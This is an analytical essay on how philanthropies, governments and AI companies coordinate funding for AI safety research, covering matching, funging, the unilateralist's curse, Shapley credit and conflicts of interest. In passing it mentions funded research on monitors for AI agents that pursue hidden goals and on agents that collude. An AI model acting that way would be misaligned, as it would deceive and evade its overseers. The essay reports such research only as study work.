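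Matches can also give a charity more sources of support, which is one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's stated aims. A laboratory with ten substantial donors is financially safer than one with the same income from a single foundation, even if the match hasn't raised its income. Karlan and List's match increased the number of donors rather than the size of gifts, which is somewhat encouraging. But they wrote only to previous donors, so the match renewed old support and found no new supporters. Under the fund's rules, gifts from existing supporters also count towards a match unless the applicant chooses to exclude them.

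Huck recommends that the funder match a gift only if it exceeds a threshold set just above the same donor's previous gift, which would address part of this problem. If a foundation gives a laboratory $100,000 every year, another $100,000 would not be matched. To get matching funds, the laboratory would have to persuade the foundation to give more or find another donor. The rule would still reward an increase that the foundation had already planned.

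## How do grantmakers avoid paying twice for the same work, or leaving it unpaid?

Suppose a large funder thinks a laboratory's new project should get $100,000, but a small donor gives the laboratory $20,000 first. The funder then adds only $80,000 and spends the other $20,000 on its next choice. Because of this funging, the small donor has in effect paid for the funder's next choice. If she thinks that choice is 80% as good as the project, her $20,000 gift was worth $16,000 to her, and if she thinks it is useless, her gift was worth nothing to her.

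The large funder may have acted reasonably. If the project can use only $100,000, ignoring her gift would have left the laboratory with $20,000 it couldn't spend well. But donors who notice that their gifts change nothing have less reason to give, and good projects may then be underfunded. Most methods of sharing costs reduce one of these problems but make the other worse.

### Why both funders may wait

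In GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014), co-founder Holden Karnofsky illustrated the problem with two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. If either learns that the other plans to fill it, they can spend their own money elsewhere, so both have a reason to hide their plans and wait.

Suppose a project costs $100,000 and two grantmakers have $100,000 each. Each rates the project at 10 points, spending $100,000 on their own next choice at 6, and spending it on the other's next choice at 0. If both offer to pay for the project, they split the cost and each spends the remaining $50,000 on their own next choice, which adds 3 points by their own rating.

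| | Bob offers to pay | Bob waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice offers to pay** | 13 points each | Alice 10, Bob 16 |
| **Alice waits** | Alice 16, Bob 10 | 6 points each |

Alice should offer to pay only if she expects Bob to wait. Suppose she knows only that he will offer with probability *p*. Offering then gives her 10 + 3*p* points on average, and waiting gives her 6 + 10*p*. The two are equal when *p* = 4/7. If both offer with that probability, the chance that both wait and the project gets nothing is (3/7)², or about 18%.

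The outcome is worse if each rates their next choice at 14 points. Splitting the cost would give each 10 + 7 = 17 points, compared with 14 if both wait. But waiting is now better for Alice whatever Bob does, since it gives her 24 points instead of 17 if he pays and 14 instead of 10 if he doesn't. The same is true for Bob, so neither funds the project, although both would gain by sharing the cost. This happens whenever the next choice is worth more than the project but less than twice as much.

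The dilemma depends on Alice and Bob each valuing their own choices above the other's. Michelle Hutchinson, commenting on Karnofsky's post, suggested that if two donors have similar values, one could pay for the whole project while the other funded whatever they jointly judged next best. That would also save the charity from handling two gifts.

### What economists found about private giving

Economists studied a more general version of this problem in the 1980s. In their model, people divide their money between a public good and private consumption, and each takes the others' gifts as fixed. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) showed that a small transfer of wealth from one giver to another leaves the total amount of the public good unchanged.

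An example with two funders illustrates the result, with projects that only one of them cares about taking the place of private consumption. Suppose Alice and Bob each have $600,000, and each measures success by multiplying the money in the shared project by the money in their own projects. Each will give to the shared project until it has as much as their own projects do. Each therefore gives $200,000, so the shared project gets $400,000 and each funder has $400,000 left for their own projects. If $100,000 moves from Alice to Bob before they give, she gives $100,000 and he gives $300,000. The shared project, Alice's own projects and Bob's own projects still get $400,000 each.

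If a third person now gives the shared project $30,000, Alice and Bob together cut their gifts by $20,000, and the project gains only $10,000. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007) note in *Twenty surprising years of BBV* that, by the same logic, a tax on givers that pays for the public good completely displaces their voluntary gifts.

Alice and Bob would both do better if the shared project had $600,000 and each kept $300,000, since 600 × 300 is more than 400 × 400. They give less than this because each pays the full cost of an extra dollar and ignores its benefit to the other. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno‐García and Myles, 2019) reviews later work, including Hal Varian's finding that two givers can both gain by subsidising each other's gifts. If Alice and Bob agree to split every dollar equally, an extra dollar for the project costs each of them 50 cents, and both will want it to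 have $600,000. Splitting the cost can therefore raise more money for the project as well as divide the cost more fairly.

The neutrality result holds only if everyone affected by the transfer keeps giving. If $300,000 moved from Alice to Bob, she would stop giving, he would give $450,000, and the project would receive more. The neutrality result also assumes that donors care only about outcomes. S. Nageeb Ali, an economist who discussed these questions with Karnofsky in 2016, pointed to a large literature on the "warm glow" people get from contributing personally. A donor who wants that feeling won't cut her gift by a full dollar for each dollar somebody else gives.

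### How GiveWell divided the bill

In 2014, GiveWell wanted the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which treats parasitic worm infections, to raise $6.3 million. A donor who planned to give SCI $1 million thought it should have up to $8.3 million, and told GiveWell about the plan. If GiveWell had kept its target, it would have recommended that other people give $1 million less, and the donor's gift would not have increased SCI's total. If the donor had not told GiveWell until the end of the giving season, SCI would have raised $7.3 million. GiveWell chose $6.8 million, midway between $6.3 million and $7.3 million, so half of the gift added to SCI's income and half replaced money from other people.

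One commenter, David Barry, proposed weighting the two totals by how much each side was directing, $3.3 million for GiveWell and $1 million for the donor. That would have given SCI about $6.53 million, so less than a quarter of the donor's gift would have added to SCI's total. The donor would have had more reason to keep the next plan secret. An even split favors small donors, which is partly why it encourages them to be honest.

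GiveWell couldn't negotiate with thousands of individuals in this way. In GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), Karnofsky compared three ways for Good Ventures to share costs with individual donors. It could wait and fill whatever gaps remained, match their gifts, or pay a fixed share regardless of what they gave. GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016) adds a mixture, in which Good Ventures would pay half and later fill part of the remaining gap. The table applies each rule to a charity with a $10 million gap and $3 million from individuals.

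| Good Ventures' rule | Good Ventures pays | Charity receives | Effect of another $1 from an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill whatever is left | $7m | $10m | Nothing |
| Match 1:1 | $3m | $6m | $2 more |
| Pay half of the gap | $5m | $8m | $1 more |
| Pay half, then half of what is left | $6m | $9m | 50 cents more |

If Good Ventures fills a charity's funding gap, that is best for the charity this year, but individual donors would eventually realise that their gifts didn't matter. Ali thought this could take a couple of years, since people in experiments respond slowly to changed incentives. Matching gives individuals the strongest reason to donate, but lets them decide how much Good Ventures spends and where.

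GiveWell chose the fixed share for 2015, but recommended that Good Ventures completely fill the most valuable gaps, which totalled $24.9 million. Its overall recommendation came to about $44.4 million, half of the gaps that it considered both good enough for Good Ventures and suitable for individuals. GiveWell admitted that it had no principled way to find the right share. It picked 50% partly because a figure based on what individuals were likely to give would have amounted to funging.

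In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Ben Hoffman called this reasoning needlessly adversarial, because other donors hadn't yet withdrawn their support, and argued that a fair share had to reflect how much larger Good Ventures was than everyone else. The objection has some force, since a charity loses money now to prevent a reaction from donors that may never come. Good Ventures dropped the 50% formula in 2016 and began to set its giving to these charities from an overall budget. But Open Philanthropy repeated that year that it didn't want a reputation for closing every funding gap it found, because other donors might then avoid the causes it cared about.

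### Fixed shares, caps and lead funders

A few large grantmakers can agree in advance what share of an organization's budget each will pay. FAR AI is an example of what such a budget might have to cover. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), its main supporters in 2025 were Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund. FAR AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, start a team for technical work on governance, train more than 20 fellows a year and hold three workshops a year instead of two.

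FAR AI's announcement doesn't specify how much each funder promised or for what, so outsiders can't tell whether the funders agreed on what share each would pay. The amounts were probably very unequal, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $919,000 recommendation that year was about 3% of $30 million.

Having each funder of such an organisation pay for a different item prevents less overlap than it seems to. If FAR AI would have run its fellowships anyway, a grant restricted to fellowships frees general income for researchers' salaries. To know what their money adds, funders need to see the whole budget, including what the organisation would cut if it raised less.

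Fixed shares are also fragile. Suppose three funders agree to pay 50%, 30% and 20% of a laboratory's $1 million budget, and the smallest withdraws. The others must either cover the missing $200,000, which rewards the withdrawal, or let the laboratory lose a fifth of its income. Ali discussed a rule for donors who can't talk to one another, in which each of *n* donors pays 1/*n* of the cost. It works only if all of them know how many donors there are and can afford the same amount.

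Some funders may prefer to cap their own share, so that the laboratory has a reason to look for other donors. The amount they pay depends on how the cap is worded. Suppose a funder will pay up to half of a $1 million budget and other donors give $300,000. If the cap is half of the planned budget, the funder can pay $500,000 and the laboratory gets $800,000. If the cap is half of what the laboratory actually receives, the funder can pay only $300,000 and the laboratory gets $600,000. The second version is effectively a 1:1 match. Either cap hurts work that no one else will fund, such as a project that is too obscure or politically awkward.

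Funders can avoid splitting the cost of each grant if one of them takes the lead in each area. A specialist learns the subject, applicants know where to apply, and other funders don't have to read the same proposals. Open Philanthropy tended towards this approach in its early years, when it preferred work that other funders neglected and suspected that formal partnerships would take a lot of staff time. But an applicant whom the lead funder misjudges has no other funder to approach, and if the lead funder leaves, as Good Ventures later left several areas, the remaining funders may not know the field well enough to take over.

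### Shared applications and lists of unfunded work

Funders need to know who has applied before they can divide the work sensibly. Oliver Habryka writes in *Lightcone Commons* that the platform imported recent live applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai. Applicants could then update their imported proposals. Other foundations can also add proposals they are already considering and share the cost with anyone on the platform who likes those proposals.

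Sharing applications among funders saves applicants from writing a separate proposal for each one, and lets funders see when several of them are about to pay for the same work. But it doesn't show them grants that an applicant is negotiating elsewhere. She may not want to mention such a grant if she expects the next offer to fall by the same amount. A funder can give her more reason to disclose it by promising to reduce its own grant by only, say, 50 cents for each dollar from elsewhere.

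Grantmakers can also publish what they didn't fund. After its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) listed where its evaluators would have sent another $5 million or $15 million. The fund's staff reran the software with larger budgets. For the first $5 million, they used Jaan Tallinn's curves to divide the money among the evaluators. His curves didn't extend further, so they divided the next $10 million in the same proportions as the round. They included only recommendations of at least $100,000 or at least 10% of what the organisation had asked for.

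The list has 55 entries, which account for about $14.2 million of the imagined $15 million. It also shows an order of priority.

| Organisation | Share of the first $5m | Share of the next $10m |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | $780,000 | $170,000 |
| FAR AI | $250,000 | $360,000 |
| METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities | $220,000 | $990,000 |
| Palisade Research | $40,000 | $420,000 |

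A donor with $100,000 could reasonably start with SecureBio, since the evaluators would have filled most of its remaining gap early. METR could have used far more money, but mostly after other projects had been funded. The figures for the next $10 million are less reliable because they are based on the assumption that Tallinn would have kept trusting the evaluators in the same proportions.

Two donors who read the same list may both fill the same funding gap. The list also reflects only one group of evaluators' views at one time. FAR AI's funders committed money throughout 2025, so its gap may have changed considerably by the time a donor acted. The fund asked donors who made significant gifts to get in touch, which could help it keep track, but it didn't publish a running total.

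Publishing a running total of donations would also cause problems. GiveWell decided in 2014 not to publish frequent updates because each gift to a charity might lead someone else to give less, and everyone would have a reason to wait. It planned to make an announcement only when a charity was sure to receive as much money as it could use well. That seems a sensible compromise for the field's lists too, since donors mainly need to know when a funding gap has closed.

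Much of the coordination probably happens in private conversations. Two grantmakers can settle questions in a short call that a public list leaves open, such as whether one would still fund a project if the other did. They can also discuss doubts about an applicant that neither would put in writing. But these conversations leave out small donors, and the grantmakers who take part may come to think alike. Luke Muehlhauser writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient Giving is advising dozens of other AI safety funders. If those funders follow its advice, they will seldom pay twice for the same work, but they will also tend to reject the same projects.

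None of these methods helps with work that nobody has proposed. Muehlhauser says many critical gaps remain because Coefficient hasn't received good applications to fill them. Somebody has to find a founder for that work, and the search takes far more staff time per dollar than splitting the cost of an existing laboratory.

### When the most optimistic funder decides

When several funders decide independently, a good project has more chances of being funded, but so does a harmful one. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of well-meaning people, any of whom can take an action that affects everyone. The action happens if even one of them thinks it is a good idea, so the most optimistic person effectively decides for the group. Their example is Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859,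 when many other people could have done so, and the rabbits became the country's most hated pest.

In their model, each person's estimate equals the action's true value plus a random error. The errors are as likely to be too high as too low, so nobody is biased. As with the S-process evaluators, if each person has an independent chance *p* of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* people does so is

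1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*.

Suppose a group wants money to publish weaknesses in the systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA. It hopes to push suppliers to fix them, but publication would help attackers more. If the project's true value is −1 and funders' estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a single funder has about a 16% chance of thinking the project good. The chance that at least one funder pays is 29% with two funders, 58% with five, and 82% with ten.

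Other decision rules reduce the danger, but some also block good work. The next table compares this project with an equally good one, worth +1, when there are five funders. One row uses a rule suggested by a commenter on *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*, in which a random panel of three evaluators sees the proposal first and stops it only if all three think it harmful.

| Rule | Chance that the harmful project gets funded | Chance that the good project gets funded |
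|---|---|---|
| Any one funder can pay | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Three-person panel, then any one funder can pay | 23% | 99.6% |
| One funder decides and the rest follow | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote of the funders | 3% | 97% |
| Any one funder can veto | 0.01% | 42% |

Majority voting does very well in this example, and Bostrom and colleagues also find that it performs close to the ideal in their model. But it requires every funder to study every proposal, and grantmakers are already short of time. It also does badly when only one funder knows enough to see why a project is good. The model leaves out this case by making all funders equally accurate. The panel needs only three people, who could change with each proposal, and it stops more than half of the harmful projects while losing very few good ones.

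A funder can also correct for the unilateralist's curse on its own. Bostrom and colleagues advise each person to estimate the action's value on the assumption that nobody else favours it. In a version of their model where good and bad actions are equally common, each person should act only if their own estimate is above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four. A funder that knows several others have seen a risky proposal and passed on it should therefore want much stronger evidence than if nobody else had looked.

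### When one refusal is enough

The more proposals are harmful, the more seriously funders should take the curse. In 2023 Kat Woods of Nonlinear, an organisation that supports AI safety projects, announced a programme that would show a single application to more than 50 funders. Claire Zabel, then a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, warned that if applicants ask enough funders, somebody will eventually pay for a harmful project. In her experience, a substantial fraction of the rejected applications in this field were for projects that seemed likely to do harm, not just too little good.

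Woods replied that those donors were already giving, and that a shared channel would let them read one another's concerns. She also doubted that informed people would agree on which projects were harmful. Other participants said this kind of argument had mainly concentrated funding decisions around Open Philanthropy.

By sharing concerns, funders could stop a harmful project, but they can also stop a good one. In the example with five funders, the chance that all five independently reject the good project is about 1 in 10,000. If the first funder's decision circulates and the others copy it, the chance rises to 16%, because only one of the five has actually judged the project.

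Funders who copy a rejection are especially likely to be misled, because most rejections don't mean that a project is harmful. As one commenter in the 2023 discussion explained, a grantmaker stops investigating once she is confident that a proposal falls below her standard. That is usually long before she knows whether it would do harm. She then has little reason to write down her doubts, since doing so takes time, the applicant may find out, and the objection may be personal, so other funders have to guess why she refused.

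Another commenter proposed a partial solution, a trusted third party who would know which funders had rejected which proposals. A cautious funder could ask the third party about a project and then speak directly to whoever had turned it down. This would reveal fewer private doubts than a shared database, and a funder could form its own opinion before asking. But it would help only when funders chose to ask, and reckless funders probably wouldn't.

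Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if people had always deferred to the group. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that such successes may be easier to remember than the failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, treats the concession as a serious weakness in their argument.

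For most research on existential risk, the greater danger is probably that one funder's refusal will lead others to refuse too. A few donors supply most of the money, and many of the others take advice from the same people, so funders tend to make the same mistakes. A mistaken grant also usually just wastes money. The balance changes for work that nobody can undo, such as publishing a method for making a pathogen more dangerous. For such work, a specific objection from one well-informed funder should be enough to make the others stop and check, but a refusal without a stated reason should not.

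### Who gets the credit?

Two funders who share a cost may each claim the whole result. In an example from *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019), Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, while projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and do 10 units each. If Alice and Bob both fund P, each can truthfully say that the 15 units would not have happened without them, so together they claim 30. Each may also prefer P because it seems to give them 15 units of credit instead of 10, even though funding Q and R would do 20 units of good in total.

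The Shapley value divides the credit so that the shares always add up to the total. Each participant's share is the average amount they add on joining, taken over every possible order of joining. If Alice joins first, she adds nothing, because $1,000 can't pay for P. If she joins second, she adds 15. Her average is 7.5, and so is Bob's. Each gets less credit for P than the 10 they would get for a smaller project, so the method correctly favours Q and R.

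With two funders, A and B, the calculation reduces to

credit for A = *v*(A) + ½ × [*v*(A and B) − *v*(A) − *v*(B)],

where *v* is the good that each could do alone or that both do together. Each funder gets what it could have achieved alone, plus half of whatever they gain or lose by acting together.

The formula also works when one donor's money displaces another's. In the example of the $100,000 project, suppose each $1,000 the project can use does one unit of good, and each $1,000 spent on the next choice does 0.8. The small donor alone would have done 20 units of good and the large funder alone 100. Together they did 116, with 100 from the project and 16 from the next choice. That is 4 less than the sum of what each would have done alone. The formula splits this loss equally, so the small donor gets 18 units of credit and the large funder gets 98. The simpler counterfactual measure credits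 the donor with 16 and the funder with 96, which leaves 4 units credited to neither.

*Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) applied this method to GiveWell's dilemma over SCI. GiveWell's even split matches the Shapley value if the donor had no worthwhile alternative use for the $1 million. A donor with a good alternative gives up something to cooperate, so the even split is too harsh on them.

Shapley values can also give odd results. Sempere points out that a person who tells a donor about a project can get as much credit as one who pays half the cost, if the project needed both people. The result also depends on how one counts the parties. If two funders are both essential to a project worth 90 units, each gets 45. If one of them is counted as two departments, both essential, the three parties get 30 each, and that funder's total rises to 60.

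A donor who uses Shapley values to choose her next grant can end up paying for work that is already funded. Suppose another funder is certain to pay for a project worth 100 units, and she could have paid for it alone. If she also gives to it, she gets 50 units of credit even though her money does no extra good. If she instead pays for a neglected project worth 40, she gets only 40 units of credit, but the total good rises from 100 to 140. Shapley values are a reasonable way for funders to divide credit for work they have already paid for. To choose her next grant, though, she should ask how the total would change if she gave, including what the other funders would then do with their money.

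## What changes when governments and AI companies share a fund with philanthropists?

Governments and AI companies that fund safety research have interests that private donors don't share. A government wants results that help its own country, and a company would rather not fund findings that embarrass it. Philanthropists have still joined them in shared funds because governments and companies have large budgets and control things that donors can't easily buy, such as access to the newest models.

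### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs the largest of these funds. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The first backers included British and Canadian public bodies, the companies Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, and private funders such as Schmidt Sciences. Later backers included OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government institute and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the new total at over £27 million (about $36 million) in February 2026.

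OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Manifund found no published figures for the other partners, so outsiders can't tell how much taxpayers, companies and philanthropists each paid.

The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals. Sixty succeeded, at most 7.5% of all applications but nearly 60% of the shortlist. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000, about 17 times the Long-Term Future Fund's average in 2022 and early 2023.

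The grants also went to people the field's usual donors might not have reached. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems, including what a system should remember and forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce. LawZero, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so people can inspect the reasoning.

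In February the UK AI Security Institute said it would open a second funding round that summer. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, without giving a reason, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Few of the 60 projects can have produced much yet, so nobody can say whether the first round justified a second.

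### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the AI Safety Fund. The four companies funded it with Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and two American foundations, Packard and Patrick J. McGovern, according to the Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023). Together they contributed just over $10 million, roughly what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety every nine or ten days in 2025.

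The Meridian Institute, an American nonprofit, administered the fund. The companies were paying people to look for dangers in their own products, and using an outside administrator partly separated them from the choice of researchers, though Meridian planned to draw on their technical expertise. The fund made its first grants in April 2024.

In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the AI Safety Fund. The fund's notice of the change described the Forum's close connection to leading AI developers as an advantage, because the Forum could direct money towards emerging safety priorities. That may be true, since the companies see new problems first. But the transfer also put the companies' association in charge of a fund meant to support independent research on them.

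The next awards came in December 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, that share more than $5 million. Most projects concern biological or cyber threats. For example, the California Institute of Technology is developing a way to detect proteins that imitate known biological threats, and Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that pursue hidden goals.

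These proposals were due in January 2025, so Meridian may have reviewed many of them before the handover. The Forum's announcement doesn't name the reviewers or explain who made the final decisions.

By November 2026 the fund had announced no further grants, and Manifund judged that it was winding down. It seems to have spent most of its money, and the companies that started it have not announced more funding. The Forum says it will spend what remains on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. There is no evidence in the record that the fund failed as a way of choosing research.

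### The call on multi-agent safety

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. Agents that behave well alone may still collude, destabilise a market or spread one another's errors when many of them interact. In June 2026, Google DeepMind announced up to $10 million for research on these dangers (*Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). Its partners are Schmidt Sciences, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, also supports the funding call.

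The partners want realistic test environments, such as simulated marketplaces, and research on how groups of agents acquire abilities that no single agent has. They also want to test the systems that agents use to establish identity and reputation, and find ways to monitor agents after companies release them.

Applicants could ask for up to $300,000, or for between $300,000 and $1 million, over one or two years. The full $10 million would pay for ten grants of $1 million or 33 of $300,000. Schmidt Sciences handles the applications, and all the funders consider each one. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, whichever partner pays for a project may attach its own conditions. Applicants therefore can't know in advance whose conditions they will have to meet.

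One selection criterion, "philanthropic fit", is whether there is a clear reason why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem. Without this test, donors could pay for work that Google would have had to do anyway. Google DeepMind is well placed to know what the industry will do on its own, but it also saves money if the other partners believe the industry will do little.

Applications closed in early August, and decisions were due in the autumn. Manifund had found no announced recipients by 1 November. Two earlier Schmidt Sciences calls on AI safety had missed their summer dates. The head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, and that departure may have contributed to the delays.

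### What the partners bring besides cash

The Alignment Project can offer cloud computing, credits for commercial AI models and regular advice from the institute's alignment researchers. A mathematician new to AI safety may benefit more from discussing ideas with an experienced researcher than from a slightly larger grant. Private investors may also back projects that could become companies.

Companies can provide computing and model access for less than donors would pay for them. For example, a company might spend £40,000 providing the model access covered by £100,000 of credits, while a donor would have to spend the full £100,000 to buy a laboratory the same access. But the laboratory can't pay salaries with credits, so the credits are worth £100,000 to it only if it would have bought that much access anyway. Free credits also give the laboratory a reason to study that company's models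 instead of a competitor's.

Government backing probably attracts people who would never apply to a small fund run by AI safety researchers. The Alignment Project drew applicants from mathematics, economics and cognitive science, and its successful projects came from eight countries, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). University departments also understand expert review and are likely to respect a grant that has passed it.

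The companies also gain legitimacy. For £5.6 million, a small sum for a company of its size, OpenAI got its name beside those of three governments' institutes on a project to keep AI under human control. Philanthropists who join the same coalition help make that association valuable.

### What the partners cost

Applicants to the AI Safety Fund waited about eleven months between the deadline and the awards, twice as long as the main 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund took. Meridian's closure probably explains some of that, so the delay is weak evidence that more partners mean slower decisions. The multi-agent call is a more direct example of one partner's rules adding time. Before Schmidt Sciences can pay a foreign university, it must confirm that the university counts as a charity under American law, and a new check can take 90 days. Schmidt Sciences also normally pays one year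 at a time, and funding for the next year depends on progress.

Partners also narrow the subject. The multi-agent call excludes lobbying and any research that aims to promote a particular policy or law. Google may not be the reason, since American law tightly restricts lobbying by private foundations. Under these rules, a team can use the grant to study how to monitor a million trading agents, but not to campaign for a law requiring companies to do it.

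The funders also wrote much of the research agenda. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* cites three papers as its inspiration, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the foundation itself. Funders usually choose subjects they already understand, and only one of these three is a company. Still, the call largely assumes that companies will release huge numbers of agents and focuses on how to make that safe. A researcher who wanted to study whether companies should delay the release would find it harder to show that her proposal fitted the call.

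The UK AI Security Institute faces a more delicate problem. It tells prospective staff that it has priority access to top models, and that access depends at least partly on the companies' goodwill. If one of its grantees found something damaging about OpenAI, the institute would have to deal with a company that had contributed a fifth of the fund and whose cooperation it needed for other work. There is no sign that this has happened, but removing OpenAI as a donor would resolve only part of the conflict, because the institute would still need its cooperation.

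### Whose money should a funder accept?

The Astralis Foundation refuses money from governments, major AI companies and their employees, so it could not take a gift from most of the Alignment Project's partners. Its rule is credible because it is easy to check, but it also excludes employees who want to give away their own salaries, and much of the field's new money is expected to come from them. As Manifund describes it, the rule doesn't mention investors, who may have just as much to lose if AI companies do badly.

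Coefficient Giving has a different problem, because it wants to invest in safety and biosecurity companies and also fund policy that would affect them. In October 2026, it announced that it would by default give away any equity it receives from these investments. The shares will go to a charity that buys mosquito nets, and neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). Coefficient expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

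This policy removes most of the incentive to protect a company's share price, but a little of it could return if Coefficient adjusts its other grants. Coefficient has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years. If the shares became worth $200 million, Coefficient might give the charity less from its ordinary budget and spend the difference elsewhere, so it would still gain when the companies did well. The charity says it could use $4 billion to $5 billion of new funding over six years, which gives Coefficient good reason not to cut its grants. The policy also covers only Coefficient's own investments, not Moskovitz and Tuna's other AI holdings.

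*We are committed to transparency* sets out FAR AI's limits on accepting money from companies. Income from AI developers, or from charities acting for them, can't exceed 10% of FAR AI's annual revenue. A laboratory with $10 million a year could lose every such client and still have at least $9 million, so it can risk offending them. FAR AI charges companies market rates where it can, to avoid subsidising them with donors' money, and promises to disclose what share of its revenue comes from this work. It may delay publishing a security flaw until the company has fixed it, but won't hold back a finding to protect a company from its competitors.

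FAR AI also received one of the AI Safety Fund's grants in 2025. Its policy leaves unclear whether money from a fund that companies and philanthropists jointly finance counts towards the 10%.

The Alignment Project's main safeguard is that the institute oversees the selection. OpenAI said its contribution would pay for more of the approved projects without affecting which ones the institute chose, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The timing supports this for the first round, because the project had opened months before the institute announced OpenAI as a partner. Anthropic and AWS had been partners from the start, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

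### Does company money change the research?

The clearest evidence is about publication and comes from paid contracts. FAR AI says it has turned down contracts from clients who wanted to restrict its right to publish. It also signs confidentiality agreements that often prevent it from discussing its tests of unreleased models, which are the tests the public would most want to read before a release. It says it always keeps the right to comment freely on models that are already public.

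Evidence about the choice of subjects is much weaker. None of the AI Safety Fund's 11 project titles suggests a study of how a particular company makes decisions or whether it keeps its safety promises. Most concern what criminals or other outsiders might do with AI, a danger that companies can discuss without admitting fault. But the fund asked for technical research on specified subjects, and its philanthropic partners may have wanted that. And Apollo's project deals with a failure of the AI systems themselves, a subject that is unflattering to the companies that build them.

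In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Redwood Research, which investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's agents, depends on a grant from Coefficient, a philanthropic funder. This one case can't show that a joint fund would have refused to pay for the investigation. Stan also notes that Coefficient's future budget depends heavily on AI companies' stock market listings.

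Joint funds could publish their reviewers' rankings beside the final awards, with the names removed from rejected proposals. Outsiders could then see whether projects critical of the companies ranked highly but rarely got money. Until funds do this, a donor has more reason to trust a joint fund with research on the mathematics of training than with an inquiry into one of its backers.

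## What happens when a dominant donor withdraws?

Three large donors have left all or part of the field since 2021. The MacArthur Foundation gave about three years' notice before it stopped funding work on nuclear weapons. The FTX Future Fund collapsed within days. Good Ventures stopped funding a few small areas while it planned to increase its giving overall. These withdrawals also affected one another. FTX's collapse seems to have disrupted a plan to replace some of MacArthur's money, and it left Dustin Moskovitz more worried about how much of the field depended on him.

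### MacArthur and nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation funded work on nuclear weapons for about four decades. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimates that it gave about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020, or 32% of the roughly $47 million a year from all private philanthropy. MacArthur's own estimate was about 45%, probably because it compared its grants with a smaller total that covered only civil society groups, mostly American ones.

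MacArthur had made nuclear security one of its "Big Bets", programmes with an ambitious goal and a deadline. It wanted a stronger and more stable system of nuclear controls by 2025, or an international agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, an outside evaluation in 2020 found that grantees had done a lot to reduce nuclear risk, but that there was no clear path from the grants to either goal. In February 2021, the foundation emailed its grantees that the programme would end. John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, told Inside Philanthropy that nobody he knew in the field had expected it (*MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*).

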